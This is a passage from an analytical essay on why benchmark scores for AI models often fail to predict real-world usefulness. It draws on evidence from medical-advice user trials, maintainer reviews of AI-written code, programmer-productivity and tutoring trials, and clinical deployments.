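A strong correlation between performance on the original and new test data helps a team choose a model, but performance can still drop a lot on the new data, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet. To forecast how well a new model will perform on the new data, the team needs earlier models' results on both datasets to estimate the line that relates them.

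The relationship was weaker for wildlife cameras. Original scores accounted for 88% of the variation among pre-trained models but only 54% among models trained from scratch. The relationship did not hold for tumour images from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. This is an extreme case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Stronger data augmentation reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

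The correlation between performance on the original data and on new data can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that this can happen when models memorise mislabelled training examples and the data contain irrelevant features. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) observed negative correlations in several real datasets. In such cases, a team that picks the model with the best original score would reject the one that works best elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues also point out that studies which select models this way can't reveal the problem, because the rejected models are never tested on the new data.

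A hospital can test several models on its own labelled images to see whether their published ranking holds. If it does, published scores are a reasonable guide to similar models. If not, the hospital has to test every candidate locally.

### How much field data help

Testing a model at one new site reveals only part of the drop in accuracy at others. The tumour model scored 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at a second. A trial at the first would have revealed about 60% of the drop at the second, but would still have overestimated accuracy there by 11 points. A developer who plans to sell to many hospitals needs to test at several and report the spread of results as well as the average.

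Data from new places also help developers choose among versions of a model. Koh and colleagues compared choosing versions on familiar data with choosing them on data from unfamiliar places that were not in the final test. The versions chosen on data from unfamiliar places did as well or better on that test.

Training on field data can bring larger gains. Adding some images from the new setting raised accuracy by about 14 points for wheat and 16 for the worst region in the satellite task. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to cope with such changes without data from the new setting, but these generally did no better than ordinary training. Sometimes finding and correcting the cause is enough, as in the silent trial of the kidney model.

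Developers also need to check confidence scores at each new site. Koyun adjusted each classifier's confidence using data from its training hospital. This made calibration at the new hospital worse in 16% of cases, and in 61% when the meaning of the labels also changed. Training on more images from the original hospital usually improved calibration at the new one if the model already worked well there, but usually made it worse if discrimination was below about 0.85. If calibration at a new site worsens as the training set grows, developers should therefore check whether the model works there at all before collecting more of the same data.

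Test results from only a handful of field cases can be misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to correct models that rely on shortcuts. In most of its datasets, the validation data contained only two examples of each rare group, such as images without the usual misleading clue. Scores on these data greatly overstated how well the corrected models would do on the test data, and using them to choose settings sometimes led to the wrong choice. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each example gets both right a quarter of the time, so a team that tries 20 such models can expect about five to get a perfect score on that group.

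## How performance changes with real users and real standards of success

Performance can change even when the data stay the same. Users may leave out facts that a test question would include, or ignore good advice. They may also judge the results by a stricter standard than the benchmark's.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

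The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a language model to consult: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
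| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to 48% for that group.

The scoring may exaggerate the 60-point gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have listed more. For the level of care, everyone had to choose one of five options, and the gap was much smaller, at about 12 points or slightly more.

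Part of the loss occurred because the models received incomplete information. They named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in seven of those.

Small omissions could change the advice people received. Two people described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

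People also failed to use good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the success rate among users was below 20%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and asks for one answer from a short list, so it doesn't test either of the steps where people went wrong.

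Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would do, even though they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and invent no symptoms. These patients did better than people and mostly struggled with different scenarios. If simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o did only about 10 points better at choosing the level of care, and no better at naming conditions. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

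The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The participants were also acting, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or might be too frightened to read a long answer. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results might differ for rare diseases.

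### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether code that passes a benchmark's tests would satisfy a software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The study used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped reporting the month before because of faulty tasks and leaked answers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three projects. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The newest of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

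Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

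The 68% human baseline is uncertain. It is based on 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. A true baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would increase it to about 30. The gap also differed by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap may reflect either the project's higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

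Some rejected changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers reviewed solutions to old problems without their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. There was some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automated score, but it disappeared when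 METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

### A benchmark with the maintainers' standard

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's experiments as a reason to build a benchmark around what maintainers would accept. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria for judging solutions to it. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

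One task asks for a new function to handle the printing of every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had listed this flaw as a reason to reject the code.

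The graders also check the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Each task's author looks for weaknesses in the criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a good but unusual one to make sure it passes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on more projects, requires larger changes and has 43% more blockers. Its task descriptions leave more for the agent to infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the program, the agent should fix both.

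The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on the previous one. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the highest and lowest of these three scores grew from about 10 points to 28. Part of the drop in scores comes from larger tasks rather than stricter standards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

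FrontierCode is probably a better guide to useful code than a benchmark that only runs tests. But Cognition hasn't shown that FrontierCode scores predict which changes maintainers accept in their daily work, and an AI model judges whether the code meets some of the criteria. The benchmark also grades only finished work, so it can't measure how much of a programmer's time an agent would save or waste.

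### Whether AI saves programmers time

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affects programmers' speed, using 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that the programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2026) therefore treats its own later survey about the benefits of AI as a flawed complement to other evidence.

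The slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

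METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and makes no difference to another of the same length. It saves 25% overall, but if programmers submit only the second task, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR believes the real gains were larger than it measured but can't tell by how much.

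The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

### How much people use a tool, and how

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports on 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's online exercises. Students seldom used the AI tutor added to the exercises, and it made little difference to the small gains the exercises produced. *The Effects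 of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

These trials don't show which tutor is best, because they differed in almost every respect, including the students' ages, the country, the software and the measure of learning. The teacher's role is a plausible reason for the good result in Sierra Leone, and low use is an obvious reason for the weak result in Tennessee. A test of whether the tutors explain fractions correctly would have missed both factors. In Sierra Leone, the strongest students gained the most, so the average may also hide a widening gap within classes.

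The timing of the measurement matters too. Lobentanzer describes a trial in which university students who studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who studied without it scored 68.5%. A company that measured only how quickly students finished their assignments could have reported a success.

Low use also reduces the benefit of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saves five minutes per appointment. In a trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX reduced the time spent on notes by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a competitor, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5%. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it reduced the time spent on notes for them by nearly 30% on average.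 Even if a test of the scribe alone had predicted that figure correctly, applying it to every visit would have overstated the benefit to the hospital threefold.

### Field results that matched or beat expectations

Breast screening is an encouraging case. Studies of stored mammograms had suggested that AI could take over part of the radiologists' reading without missing more cancers. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammograms as usual. For the other half, AI highlighted suspicious areas and chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Over the next two years, 82 cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign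 that radiologists missed more cancers with AI.

The results probably matched well partly because the field resembled the test. The software received standard images, fixed rules determined how its output was used, and nobody had to describe symptoms to it. But AI doesn't help with every kind of image reading. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists using AI read chest X-rays no better than they did without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

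Lobentanzer's review also includes a trial in which programmers built a small web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, though they estimated the gain at only about 35%. Everyone did the same task, and it needed no knowledge of an existing project, which may explain why the result differs so much from METR's.

Among 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the most experienced sometimes gave slightly worse service. This is good evidence of a benefit in the field, but it doesn't show that earlier tests had predicted it. Epic's second sepsis model is better evidence on that point, because Epic had published scores that outsiders could check.

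### What the reviews can and can't show

Lobentanzer concludes that expectations "systematically overestimate" the benefits of AI agents. He doesn't explain how he chose his studies, and programmers in the Copilot trial underestimated their gain, which contradicts his conclusion. His sepsis example is the first Epic model, not the second. For IBM's Watson for Oncology, he compares 96% agreement with doctors on lung cancer to 49% in a later Korean study of colon cancer. The difference between the diseases may explain part of that gap. His practical advice doesn't depend on his claim about all agents. He recommends that organisations state the expected benefit as a number, subtract the time people spend checking the AI's work, and later measure the result in the same units.

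Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which benchmarks were a poor guide to usefulness. They variously give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24. They describe the gap between benchmarks and usefulness as systematic, but every case is a failure, and they give no rule for choosing cases. They could have filled a similar table with successes if they had looked only for those. Several entries also don't compare test results with performance in the field. In one, they infer from older research on memory that AI summaries probably harm learning, and another concerns false alarms from heart monitors.

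Their main, more modest claim is that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a system is useful. A few clear cases, such as the trial by Bean and colleagues, are enough to show that it isn't sufficient. To find out how often benchmark scores are misleading, researchers would have to select systems before knowing how they performed in practice. Patel and colleagues came closer to this by collecting outside studies of Epic's models regardless of the results. They found that some models matched Epic's figures while others fell far short.

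### What better models may fix

Better models will probably avoid many of the faults that METR's maintainers found, such as incomplete fixes and code that ignores a project's conventions. Developers can track this progress without a new user trial, because benchmarks such as FrontierCode put the maintainers' requirements in writing.

A better model could also prevent some of the failures in medical advice, for example by asking whether the headache came on suddenly instead of waiting for the user to mention it. But in the trial, people gave a relevant condition in their final answers at most about half as often as the models mentioned one. If the models had mentioned one in every conversation and people had still used it only half the time, the success rate would have been about 50%, hardly better than the control group's. A model that gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities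 might persuade more people, but only a trial with users can show whether it does.

Such a trial needs results for people with the AI, people without it and, ideally, the AI alone, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend. Bean and colleagues needed a control group to learn that the models brought no benefit. METR's second trial shows that control groups get harder to recruit once people depend on a tool, so it's best to run the comparison early. For later studies, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay.

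Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to save money, after checking them against data from real use. That check would have to be strict, because simulated patients poorly predicted the results with real people. User trials can also be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time cost extra, but a developer could reuse the scenarios and scoring for each new model. Trials of learning take longer because researchers have to wait to test what students remember, for example after 45 days.
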